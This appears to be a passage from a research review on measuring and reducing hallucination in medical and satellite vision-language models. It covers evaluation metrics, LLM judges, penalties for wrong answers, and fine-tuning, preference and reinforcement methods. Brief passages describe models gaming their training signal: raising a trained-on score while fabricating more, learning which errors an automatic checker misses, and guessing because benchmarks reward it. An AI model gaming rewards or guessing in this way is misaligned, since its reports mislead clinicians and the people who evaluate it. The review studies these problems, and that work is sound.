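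The reference reports are unreliable, like the report-based labels in *HalluCXR*. Radiologists in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues judged 30 of the 97 original reports clinically unacceptable.

Newer work tries to tie the metrics more closely to clinical harm. *CRIMSON* (2026) weights errors by severity and tests whether a metric ranks reports the way three chest radiologists do. *ReEvalMed* (2025) argues that correlating with radiologists' error counts doesn't make a metric reliable, particularly since many metrics rely on the same 50 reference reports. These tools are all made for radiology language. The satellite studies covered earlier used human experts or general AI judges instead.

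### Does the answer depend on the image?

A tuned model can score better because it has learned which answers are common, without using the image any better. False-premise questions, which assume something the image doesn't show, partly test for this. The test also needs matching questions with true premises, because otherwise a model that rejected every premise would get full marks.

Benchmarks in which a model has to accept or reject statements, such as *Med-StepBench*, need a similar balance between true and false statements. About 71% of the statements in its anatomy step are false, so a model could reach about 71% accuracy by rejecting them all. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding a plausible but false explanation made models much more likely to accept a false statement.

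We can also ask the model the same questions without the images. Suppose a general model answers 60% correctly with the images and 50% without them, while its tuned version scores 75% and 70%. Accuracy with the images has risen by 15 points, but most of that gain came from better guessing, because the images now add only 5 points instead of 10.

A blank image can make the test too obvious, as Gurram and colleagues' grey rectangles did. Swapping in another patient's X-ray is harder to detect, and it also exposes template output.

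To look for the language prior, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a text-only model on captions and checked how highly it ranked each object word given the words before it. After "A plate of food with broccoli and a", it ranked "fork" first, the same object that a captioning model had hallucinated. Models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that the text-only model would also have made. Such a match suggests that an error came from the language prior but doesn't prove it, since the captioning model could also have misread an object in the image as one whose name was likely to come next.

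### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to grade free-form answers, since keyword programs miss paraphrases and experts are expensive. Such judges make errors of their own. Suppose a judge flags a share $s$ of the faulty answers and a share $f$ of the clean ones. If the true error rate is $p$, the measured rate is

$$sp + f(1-p)$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.2$, a true fall from 40% to 20% looks like a fall from 48% to 34%, so the improvement appears smaller than it is. If the judge treats the two models differently, the measured difference may even have the wrong sign. Fine-tuning often changes the length and style of answers, and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) notes that judges sometimes accept wrong answers when they are long.

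Human experts should therefore grade a sample of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them. Comparing their grades with those of an automated judge would reveal disagreements like the one in *HalluCXR*, where the Gemini judge flagged most of the outputs that people considered clean.

### Counting loops

Zhao and colleagues define the adjacent repetition rate as the share of tokens that are the same as the token before. For an output of $M$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_M$,

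$$\text{ARR} = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{i=2}^{M} \mathbf{1}(y_i = y_{i-1})$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. The output "left left left left" has a rate of 1. But "Small left effusion. Small left effusion." has a rate of 0, however many times the model writes it, because no token directly follows itself. The measure suits the stuttering of the diffusion models for which the group designed it, and misses most loops in ordinary models.

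A better rule for those is to count an output as a loop if it hit the token limit and contains repeated spans, for example the same ten tokens at least five times. Both conditions are necessary because a long table can reach the limit without looping, and a normal report may repeat "no evidence of" several times. The rule still misses loops that end before the limit and loops in which a number changes with each repetition, as in the reference lists that *Nougat* produced. It can also wrongly flag a long table with many identical rows. Both models need the same token limit, or the one with the lower limit will hit it more often.

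Loops are often rare, so small tests can miss them. If a model loops on 1.5% of pages, as *Nougat* did on its test set, the chance of seeing no loop in 100 pages is $0.985^{100}$, or 22%. As a rule of thumb, if none of $n$ outputs contains a loop, the true rate could still be as high as $3/n$, which is 3% for 100 pages.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this rewards hallucination. If a model is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but admits uncertainty. Developers use these rankings to choose models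 and training methods, so they end up with models that tend to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. The expected score for answering is

$$p - L(1-p)$$

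which is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $t = L/(1+L)$ and solve for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% a penalty of 3, and 90% a penalty of 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model assigns a 60% probability to a collapsed lung, reporting it has an expected score of 0.2 points when the penalty is 1 and -0.6 points when the penalty is 3.

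Penalising wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one, it scores −56.2 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. A model that never answered would score 0, which is better than either.

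This scheme fits single questions better than whole reports. A radiology report contains many statements, and leaving out a real finding shouldn't count as a harmless abstention. An evaluation could let the model mark a finding as uncertain and refer it to a radiologist, and score those referrals separately. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers.

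### What a fair test of fine-tuning needs

A specialised model should be compared with its own base model, because a comparison with some other general model mixes the effect of the domain data with differences in size, age and architecture. Both models should get the same images, resolution and decoding settings.

Prompts, by contrast, should be chosen separately for each model. A tuned model may have learned one particular format, while its base model needs clearer instructions, and the LLaVA captions show how much a few words can matter. To keep the comparison fair, evaluators should try the same number of prompts on each model, choose the best for each on a separate set of images, and then use the test set once.

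Small differences need confidence intervals. If errors fall from 30% to 20% on two separate sets of 100 images, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 22 percentage points, so the tuned model could be slightly worse. With 1,000 images in each set, it runs from about 6 to 14 points. Testing both models on the same images usually narrows the interval. Images of the same patient are not independent, so the calculation has to resample whole patients rather than single images. Xu and colleagues' software includes tests of this general kind, namely bootstrap and permutation tests.

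The test images must not appear in the training data, or a model can look better than it is. When Rohrbach and colleagues moved to a harder test with new combinations of objects, the share of captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one model, TopDown. It fell from 7.4% to 6.2% for another, Neural Baby Talk, but that model's object detector had seen some of the test images during training. In medicine, training and test images have to be split by patient, because two X-rays of the same person can be nearly identical. Public test sets may also have leaked into the base model's web data.

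Finally, some of the test data should come from another hospital, sensor or region. A model tuned and tested at one hospital can score higher by learning that hospital's mix of diseases and style of writing. Better results on images from a second hospital are much stronger evidence that it has learned to read X-rays.

### Does better evaluation reduce errors?

There is some direct evidence that models guess less when told that wrong answers are penalised, but the best of it comes from text questions without images. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA and found that they abstained more when the question stated a higher penalty. With a penalty of 1, stating it raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Since models that abstain more are unlikely to get more answers right, most of the gain probably came from fewer wrong ones. Conversely,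 when the instructions told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%, while its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points.

However, stating the penalties didn't make the models well calibrated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they were still answering questions they should have skipped.

Scoring also affects which version of a model a developer would choose. The same study tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

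| Model | Correct, no safeguard (%) | Correct, safeguard (%) | Wrong, no safeguard (%) | Wrong, safeguard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard improved every model's score. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not that it has changed any company's choice of model.

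Using a better metric as a training reward is more direct. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) rewards a model for its RadGraph scores and evaluates it with a different RadGraph score, GREEN and other measures. Evaluating with different measures is sensible because the CIDEr experiment showed that a model can raise the score it trains on while fabricating more. A gain in GREEN is therefore better evidence of improvement than a gain in RadGraph. The evidence would be most convincing if radiologists who had no part in designing the reward counted fewer errors in the model's reports.

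One attempt to turn a metric into a safety guarantee for X-ray reports has worked poorly. Conformal prediction uses past cases with known results to decide how many candidate reports a system must offer so that at least one is acceptable with a chosen probability. Kontogeorgis and colleagues set the probability at 70% and used CheXbert to define "acceptable". One method needed nearly all of the ten available reports. Another needed about five, but radiologists found an acceptable report among them only 67% to 68% of the time.

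Replacing CheXbert with the radiologists' own judgements didn't help much. With these stricter labels, the second method needed 5.5 to 8.6 reports on average, and one version failed to produce a usable set in 69 of 100 attempts. Only 39% of the generated reports were acceptable, and a doctor who receives eight reports still has to decide which one to believe.

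## When does domain fine-tuning reduce hallucination?

Domain fine-tuning reduces hallucination most reliably when a model must use the image to do well in training. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning only partly meets this condition, because it rewards matching a reference text, and a model can match much of that text without using the image.

### What the supervised loss rewards

Let $y^*_1, \dots, y^*_L$ be the tokens of a reference answer, such as the report a radiologist wrote. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise

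$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y^*_i \mid v, q, y^*_{<i})$$

Each term is the penalty for one token. It is zero if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. Every token counts equally, and the image $v$ is only one of the things the model can use to predict each token.

Fine-tuning can reward a model very little for using the image, as an invented example shows. Suppose 5% of patients have a collapsed lung, and every report says either "no pneumothorax" or "a pneumothorax". A model that ignores the image and always gives "no" a probability of 0.95 has an average penalty of 0.20 at that word. Reading every X-ray perfectly would reduce that penalty to zero. If learning the hospital's writing style reduces the penalty by 0.5 per token, the total reduction over a 60-token report is 30, which is 150 times the reduction from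 identifying every collapsed lung.

The balance of the training data affects how much ignoring the image increases a model's loss. If half the patients had a collapsed lung, the loss at that word for a model that ignored the image would be 0.69 instead of 0.20. If every training question about a ship came with a picture of a ship, assuming that the ship is there would never increase the loss.

The loss also doesn't measure whether a report makes sense as a whole. *RadHiera*, a 2025 paper on report generation, points out that the loss does nothing to keep the diagnostic summary consistent with the findings above it.

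Domain fine-tuning can improve a model's caption style while making some of its answers less accurate. In *On Domain-Specific Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained the general model LLaVA-v1.6-8B on satellite captions and on tasks that GPT-4o had written from them. The model's score for writing captions in the style of one of the training collections rose from 26.1 to 74.2, but its score on questions about flooded areas fell from 70.0 to 58.1.

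### Which part to train

The four causes of error described earlier call for training different parts of the model.

| Cause of the error | Part to train | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | Encoder | Later parts can't restore a detail that the encoder has lost |
| Mapping failure | Projector or language model | The detail is there, but the model hasn't connected it with a name |
| Misunderstood term | Language model | The missing knowledge is about words |
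| Strong language prior | Language model | New data can correct the prior, or make it less useful for predicting the answer |

Two experiments described earlier support the first two rows. Training only LLaVA's projector greatly improved its accuracy on ImageNet, and training MedGemma's encoder improved its classification of children's X-rays.

But a trainable encoder doesn't necessarily improve. In *Beyond Language Optimization*, Zuo, Lu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on chest X-ray reports, then used reinforcement learning to reward clinically accurate ones. The second stage improved the reports by about the same amount whether or not the encoder was frozen. They then swapped the encoders between the models from before and after that stage. The clinical scores hardly changed, and the projector had stayed frozen throughout, so the gains must have come from the language model.

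In a sample of 100 cases with 178 findings, reinforcement training corrected 44 errors and introduced 20. For more than 70% of the corrected findings, maps of which image areas influenced the report changed little after training. Such maps are weak evidence of what a model uses, but the result of the encoder exchange agrees with them.

Zuo and colleagues then trained the visual side directly. They copied the model and trained only the copy's encoder on 38,552 questions about whether a finding was present in a marked region of the chest. When the copy answered correctly and the original didn't, they put the copy's visual tokens for that region into the original. They kept the cases where this made the correct answer more likely. Finally, they trained a small adapter between the encoder and the projector to reproduce the useful changes and leave the visual tokens for the rest of the image unchanged.

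These are the results for MedGemma 4B, measured on the reports it wrote before and after this step.

| Finding | Precision before (%) | Precision after (%) | Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 45.4 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 70.8 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) | 0.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 |
| Enlarged heart | 52.4 | 56.4 | 62.2 | 68.4 |
| Pleural effusion | 65.2 | 69.0 | 77.8 | 82.4 |
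| Ten other categories | 67.2 | 67.9 | 58.2 | 58.1 |

For the four targeted findings, the model missed fewer cases, and a larger share of those it reported were real. This suggests that it made better use of the image, since a model that had only become more cautious would have missed more cases. The benefit didn't extend to the other categories. The full method raised the overall F1 from 60.4 to 63.0, but a version that used a simpler adapter and copied the visual tokens without first checking that they helped lowered it to 56.5.

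The test images came from MIMIC-CXR, the same hospital collection as the training images, and the labels came from reports. The final model also did well on IU X-Ray, a collection from elsewhere that it hadn't trained on, but the researchers compared it there only with other systems, not with its own earlier version.

### Correcting endoscopy reports

For *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 Omni write short reports on 1,816 endoscopy images. Four gastroenterologists marked and corrected the sentences containing hallucinations. Only 30% of the original reports were fully correct. The resulting dataset, Gut-VLM, has 1,450 images for training and 366 for testing.

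The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune four general models in two ways. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learned to write the corrected report. In what they call hallucination-aware fine-tuning, it learned to find and correct the faulty sentences in ChatGPT's draft. The table shows how well each model's reports answered 12 diagnostic questions, such as how many polyps there are and whether there is bleeding.

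| Base model | Before tuning (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | Correction training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 50.9 | 83.1 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 65.2 | 83.7 | 88.8 |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.6 | 83.3 | 90.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl-2B | 55.3 | 82.9 | 88.4 |

Each tuned model is compared with the base model it was tuned from, and the gains are large for so few images. When asked the 12 questions directly, LLaVA scored 49.3% before tuning and 87.9% after, so the gains aren't simply due to the tuned models knowing which topics a report should cover.

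The advantage of correction training is less convincing. The word overlap between these models' reports and the reference reports was 0.85 to 0.89, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 after ordinary fine-tuning, but ChatGPT's uncorrected drafts already scored 0.87. The correcting models probably also received the draft during testing and copied most of it. If so, the fair comparison is with the drafts, which were correct on 86.0% of the questions, and correction training added two to five points. That gain would still be useful, but it wouldn't show that the models hallucinate less when they write reports without another model's draft.

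An expert rated 30 of LLaVA's reports from each version on a five-point scale. Reports scored much higher with ordinary tuning (3.24) than with no tuning (1.90), but only slightly higher with correction training (3.36) than with ordinary tuning. That slight difference is smaller than the variation in the expert's repeated ratings of the same report, which was about 11%.

Gut-VLM measures accuracy without separating fabrications from omissions. The training and test images also come from one collection with eight categories, so the models may have learned which answers usually go together. Khanal and colleagues didn't repeat the test with blank or swapped images to check this.

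### Questions about things that aren't there

A more direct way to reduce fabrication is to train on false-premise questions. Pang, Weng and colleagues (2024) did this for satellite and aerial images in *VHM*. They started from LLaVA's weights and trained every part of the model on 1.4 million images with detailed captions. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the rest on instructions that included about 45,000 questions on the presence, colour and position of objects. About 13,000 of these had a false premise, such as asking for the colour of a ship that isn't there or of any object in a greyscale image.

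Of the 13,000 training questions about colour, 5,000 had a false premise. A model couldn't tell from the wording alone whether to answer or object, so checking the image would lower its supervised loss.

| Question type | LLaVA-1.5, correct (%) | VHM, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the object present? | 70.4 | 85.1 |
| Colour, object present | 67.0 | 81.5 |
| Colour, object absent | 23.3 | 93.3 |
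| Colour, greyscale image | 42.0 | 93.0 |
| Position in the image, object present | 61.6 | 76.8 |
| Position in the image, object absent | 12.0 | 90.7 |
| Position relative to another object, true premise | 34.7 | 47.5 |
| Position relative to another object, false premise | 31.7 | 87.7 |

This is the clearest reduction in fabrication among the supervised cases. VHM's answers to questions with true premises also improved, so it wasn't simply objecting to everything. By contrast, CogVLM, another general model in the test, objected to every colour question about a greyscale image but answered only 31% of the ordinary colour questions correctly.

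Fine-tuning on false-premise questions worked better when the model had first been trained on satellite captions. Pang and colleagues average these scores into one figure for honesty, and their formula gives 47.6% for LLaVA-1.5. A version they fine-tuned on the questions without the caption training scored 61.7%, and one with both kinds of training scored 80.5%. A model can't reliably say that an image contains no ships unless it can recognise them. Because the caption stage trained all parts of the model at once, the experiment can't show whether the encoder or the language model benefited more.

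The test questions use the same two image collections and the same four question types as the training questions. It is therefore unknown whether VHM would object to an unfamiliar kind of false premise, such as a question about damage to an undamaged bridge.

Zhou and colleagues, whose satellite benchmark also contains false premises, built a training set of 30,000 question-answer pairs. They report that their methods raised the share of hallucination-free answers by up to 21.6 percentage points, but those methods include changes to the prompt and to how the software picks tokens, so the figure doesn't measure fine-tuning alone.

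### Higher accuracy without a count of fabrications

The broadest evidence for domain fine-tuning measures only accuracy. For their main experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to turn an image and its caption into a question with a short answer and a longer explanation. A language model then checked whether the answer and explanation agreed, and the researchers kept the roughly 30% of tasks that passed. This filter removes contradictions but misses mistakes that appear in both.

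They fine-tuned three general models on the remaining tasks and the original captions, and called the resulting models AdaMLLM. The biomedical set drew on about half a million image-caption pairs, the food set on 130,000 and the satellite set on 40,000. The table gives some of the scores before and after fine-tuning.

| Test | LLaVA-v1.6-8B | Qwen2-VL-2B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology, yes/no and similar questions (VQA-RAD) | 56.3 → 81.3 | 46.7 → 76.1 | 63.6 → 79.8 |
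| Naming dishes (Food101) | 47.9 → 65.3 | 73.9 → 72.0 | 80.8 → 82.2 |
| Identifying ingredients (FoodSeg103) | 38.9 → 42.0 | 19.9 → 23.9 | 47.6 → 42.0 |
| Satellite scene types (CLRS) | 54.3 → 66.9 | 48.9 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 64.9 |
| Flooded areas (FloodNet) | 70.0 → 72.0 | 55.7 → 62.2 | 60.8 → 62.1 |

With the better-written biomedical captions, scores were higher than the true base model's in 42 of 45 comparisons, covering 15 tests and three models. This is strong evidence that domain data improves accuracy in more than one field, although some tests, including those for recipes and satellite captions, share sources with the training data.

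A higher score on yes/no questions does not by itself show that a model invents fewer findings, because it could also come from fewer missed findings or better guesses. Better guessing is a real possibility in radiology, where Nourbakhsh and colleagues' probe answered many questions correctly from black images.

MedQwen does have a fabrication measure, but lacks the right comparison. Nejati Manzari, Asgariandehkordi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Spectral LoRA*, built it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B using several sets of LoRA matrices, called experts. A small router chooses two of the eight experts for each token, so a layer computes

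$$W x + \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\, s\, B_i A_i x$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $S(x)$ the chosen experts, $g_i(x)$ the weight the router gives each one and $s$ a fixed scaling factor. The idea is that pathology slides and X-rays can use different experts, and training on one kind of image interferes less with the other. Each expert starts from a different part of the original weight matrix.

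The researchers had the models write chest X-ray reports, then used a medical version of CHAIR to compare the findings with those in the real reports.

| Model | Fabricated findings (CHAIR, %) | Recall of key findings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQwen | 6.2 | 37.2 |
| CheXagent (medical) | 6.9 | 33.9 |
| RadFM (medical) | 6.9 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 33.7 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 20.9 | 25.2 |

MedQwen fabricated about half as often as GPT-4o and identified slightly more of the key findings, so its lower rate didn't come from reporting fewer findings. It still missed nearly two thirds of the key findings. The hallucination tables leave out Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they can't show how much fine-tuning changed the hallucination rate. MIMIC-CXR also supplied training data and part of the hallucination tests.

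The accuracy tests do include the base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It averaged 49.3% over four sets of medical questions, compared with 68.2% for MedQwen and 60.1% for a version with a single LoRA module. Fine-tuning without routing therefore produced a little over half of the gain. Nejati Manzari and colleagues didn't run the same comparison for fabrication.

### Preference pairs

Sometimes a model learns to hallucinate from the reference text. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one and write that the heart is "unchanged". A model trained on these reports but given only the current image learns to mention earlier exams it was never shown.

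Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, tried to stop a model they had trained on MIMIC-CXR from referring to earlier exams it had invented. They had GPT-4 delete references to earlier exams from 19,806 reports. They then trained one version of the model to reproduce the edited reports and three others with direct preference optimization (DPO), using the edited report as the better answer and the original as the worse one. The DPO versions differed in how much weight they gave to lines unrelated to earlier exams.

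RadCliQ, in the last column, combines several measures of report quality, and lower scores are better. The major-error figures come from an expert check of 33 X-ray studies.

| Training | Lines per report mentioning an earlier exam | Reports with a major error (%) | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.34 | 64 | 1.39 |
| Supervised, edited reports | 1.28 | 61 | 1.01 |
| DPO, all lines equal | 0.42 | 64 | 1.34 |
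| DPO, unrelated lines at half weight | 0.28 | 85 | 1.42 |
| DPO, unrelated lines ignored | 0.39 | 70 | 1.36 |

DPO removed between two thirds and four fifths of these fabrications, while supervised fine-tuning removed almost none. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that cleaner data isn't enough and that the DPO loss is necessary. I think their data shows only that DPO works better when the data is partly cleaned. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, and by the paper's count the edited reports still contained 1.17 such lines on average. The supervised model wrote 1.28, so it had learned to roughly match its training data. DPO coped with the same imperfect edits because it learned from the difference between the two versions of each report.

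Reducing mentions of earlier exams also didn't make the reports better overall. Supervised fine-tuning gave by far the best RadCliQ score. The DPO version that invented the fewest earlier exams had the most reports with major errors, although the rise from 64% to 85% amounts to only seven reports. Preference tuning suppressed the behaviour targeted by the preference pairs, but the model read the X-rays about as well as before or worse.

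A similar trade-off appears with everyday photographs. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes models trained to prefer answers with fewer invented objects. When the researchers let the model move further from its starting point, it invented fewer objects but also mentioned slightly fewer of the real ones.

For whole medical reports, the choice of preference pairs matters a great deal. If the radiologist's report is paired with the model's own, the two differ in wording as well as in facts, and the model may learn to prefer the radiologist's wording. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses pairs whose wording is as similar as possible. A program listed the fabricated, missing and wrongly negated findings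 in the model's report, then GPT-4o rewrote the report with the facts corrected. This corrected version became the preferred answer.

They also made the preference depend on the image. For each pair, they searched the training data for a similar X-ray that the model's original, wrong report would describe correctly. With that second X-ray as the input, they treated the wrong report as the preferred one, so a model that ignores the image can't satisfy both preferences.

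They tested the method on two report-writing models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. For the simpler one, R2GenGPT, preference tuning on the text alone raised the RadGraph score from 0.260 to 0.278, and adding the image exchange raised it to 0.297, so about half the gain depended on the exchange. When the researchers used the radiologists' original reports as the preferred answers, word overlap improved slightly, but clinical accuracy was worse than with the rewritten reports. When GPT-4o corrected reports without the list of errors, preference tuning made the stronger model, RADAR, less accurate than before.

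Hu and colleagues' program counts fabrications and omissions separately, but they report only combined clinical scores, so it isn't clear which fell more. They also found that the model had become more certain of its correct findings. This isn't reassuring on its own, because they didn't measure whether the model had also become more certain of its wrong ones.

### Rewarding correct findings

Reinforcement training can reward the facts in a report without requiring particular wording. For each image, the model writes a group of reports and a program scores them. In GRPO, the most common method in these studies, report $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the advantage

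$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

*Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) uses this method to build UniRG-CXR from Qwen3-VL-8B. The team first used supervised fine-tuning on chest X-ray reports, then rewarded agreement with the reference report, and finally added a reward of $1/(\text{errors}+1)$, where a language model counts the clinical errors. If four reports contain 0, 1, 1 and 3 errors, this part of the reward is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The advantages are about 1.6, −0.2, −0.2 and −1.1, so training makes even a report with one error less likely when the model can write one with no errors.

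Four radiologists then examined reports from UniRG-CXR and three other models alongside the X-rays. They counted clinically significant fabrications and omissions separately, which few of these studies do. The table gives the average number per report.

| Model | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| MedVersa (medical) | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
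| MedGemma (medical) | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR made 41% fewer significant false findings than GPT-5 and 10% fewer significant omissions. With minor errors included, the two systems made nearly the same number of errors per report (2.49 and 2.58). The radiologists didn't grade Qwen3-VL-8B itself, so these results show that the finished system is good, but not how much each stage of training contributed. The test reports came from a collection that had also supplied training data.

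In one controlled comparison that isolated the effect of the error-counting reward, the number of clinical errors fell steadily when the model was trained with the reward, but fluctuated without clear improvement when it was trained without it. However, the same kind of automatic count served as both the reward and the test, so some of the fall may reflect the model learning which errors the count misses. Liu and colleagues also tested the approach on two collections kept out of training, where it still beat the earlier models on automatic measures.

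Gundersen and colleagues provide the comparison with an untouched base model by applying reinforcement training directly to the general Qwen3-VL, with no supervised stage on X-ray reports. Its reports improved enough to beat those of a version with supervised training alone on some measures. The GREEN score also rose, although it wasn't part of the reward. Since GREEN penalises both fabrications and omissions, this is good evidence of fewer errors overall, but it doesn't show which kind fell. The improvement also suggests that the general model already contained a fair amount of information about X-rays that it wasn't using well, which would fit the encoder exchange by Zuo and colleagues.

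A single score for a whole report doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stricter reward that first checks whether the model located each region of the chest, and only then whether it described the findings there correctly. *HERO* (2026) also divides the reward among parts of the output and reports fewer clinical hallucinations.

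### What the successful cases have in common

Expert-corrected data helps, but not all of these successes relied on it. Pang and colleagues checked every question in their honesty dataset by hand, but they used Gemini to write their 1.4 million captions, and only about 82% of the details in a sample of those captions were accurate. Training on them still gave a better honesty score (78.6%) than training on a similar number of captions from SkyScript (65.4%), another collection whose captions were 96% accurate but much shorter. Detail seems to have mattered more than accuracy, at least at that stage.

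There is better evidence for training on examples whose correct answer is "not present". They are central to VHM, and Zuo and colleagues used region questions that could only be answered "present" or "absent". Fabrication fell in both cases, in one without more omissions and in the other without worse answers to ordinary questions. But neither team trained an otherwise identical model without the negative examples, so the exact contribution of these examples is unknown.

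Several of the methods also train on mistakes. Preference tuning contrasts a wrong report with a better one, reinforcement training lowers the probability of the model's worse attempts, and Zuo and colleagues selected regions that the model had misread. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning shows a model only correct answers, so it never directly penalises a particular hallucination. Hu and colleagues' method worked less well when the two reports also differed in style, which is the best evidence that the contrast has to be about facts.

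Most of the tests use images from the same source as the training data, so the results on IU X-Ray, a separate collection, are especially useful. Hu and colleagues trained on MIMIC-CXR and compared each model with its earlier version on both collections. Preference tuning raised RADAR's F1 for 14 categories of finding from 0.627 to 0.654 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.546 to 0.580 on IU X-Ray. The gain was no smaller on IU X-Ray, but the tuned model still did worse there than the untuned model had done on MIMIC-CXR.

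## Do specialised models hallucinate less than general ones?

Specialised models don't reliably hallucinate less than general ones, and in two prominent comparisons of hallucination they did much worse. But those comparisons set medical models against newer or larger general models rather than the models they were built from. Researchers who did compare medical models with their own base models mostly measured accuracy on questions with fixed answers. On those questions, two medical models from 2023 gained almost nothing from their specialised training, while Google's MedGemma gained a lot.

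### Two medical models and their bases

LLaVA-Med (7 billion parameters) and Med-Flamingo (9 billion) are open medical models. LLaVA-Med is the first version of LLaVA with further training on images and captions from medical papers, and Med-Flamingo is a version of OpenFlamingo with further training on medical papers and textbooks. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compared each model with its exact base, so the models in a pair differed only in their medical training. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) added a test with both models in each pair fine-tuned on the task itself.

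The models answered eight sets of questions about medical images. The three largest were VQA-RAD (272 questions) and SLAKE (415), which cover radiology, and PathVQA (3,391), which covers pathology. The other five had 25 questions each and came from academic exams in subjects such as pharmacy and public health. All the questions had fixed answers, such as "yes" or "no".

The researchers chose prompts separately for each model. They tried 11 formats, which differed in details such as capital letters, punctuation and brackets, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions. For prompts that also contained three solved examples, they combined the 11 formats with 10 sets of examples and chose from the 110 resulting versions.

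They then checked whether each difference could be due to chance. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the medical model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let $b_i$ be the same for the base model. The difference in accuracy over $n$ questions is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - b_i)$$

The researchers drew $n$ questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and recalculated $\Delta$. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. The medical model won if the whole interval was above zero, lost if the whole interval was below zero, and tied otherwise.

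| Test | LLaVA-Med against its base | Med-Flamingo against its base |
|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt (8 sets) | 1 win, 5 ties, 2 losses | 0 wins, 7 ties, 1 loss |
| Three examples in the prompt (8 sets) | 1 win, 5 ties, 2 losses | 0 wins, 8 ties, 0 losses |
| After fine-tuning on the task (3 sets) | 0 wins, 2 ties, 1 loss | 1 win, 2 ties, 0 losses |

The medical models won 3 of the 38 comparisons and lost 6. In the last row, both models in a pair trained on the same task questions, so the result shows whether earlier medical training helped. Med-Flamingo gained 3.5 points on PathVQA from that earlier training, while LLaVA-Med had no wins.

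Some of the ties are weak evidence that the models are equally accurate. With 25 questions, two models that disagree on half of them would have to be about 28 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant. On PathVQA, just over two points would be enough, so a tie there means that the models were about equally accurate. Accuracy within each pair was also similar on VQA-RAD and SLAKE when the models answered without task fine-tuning.

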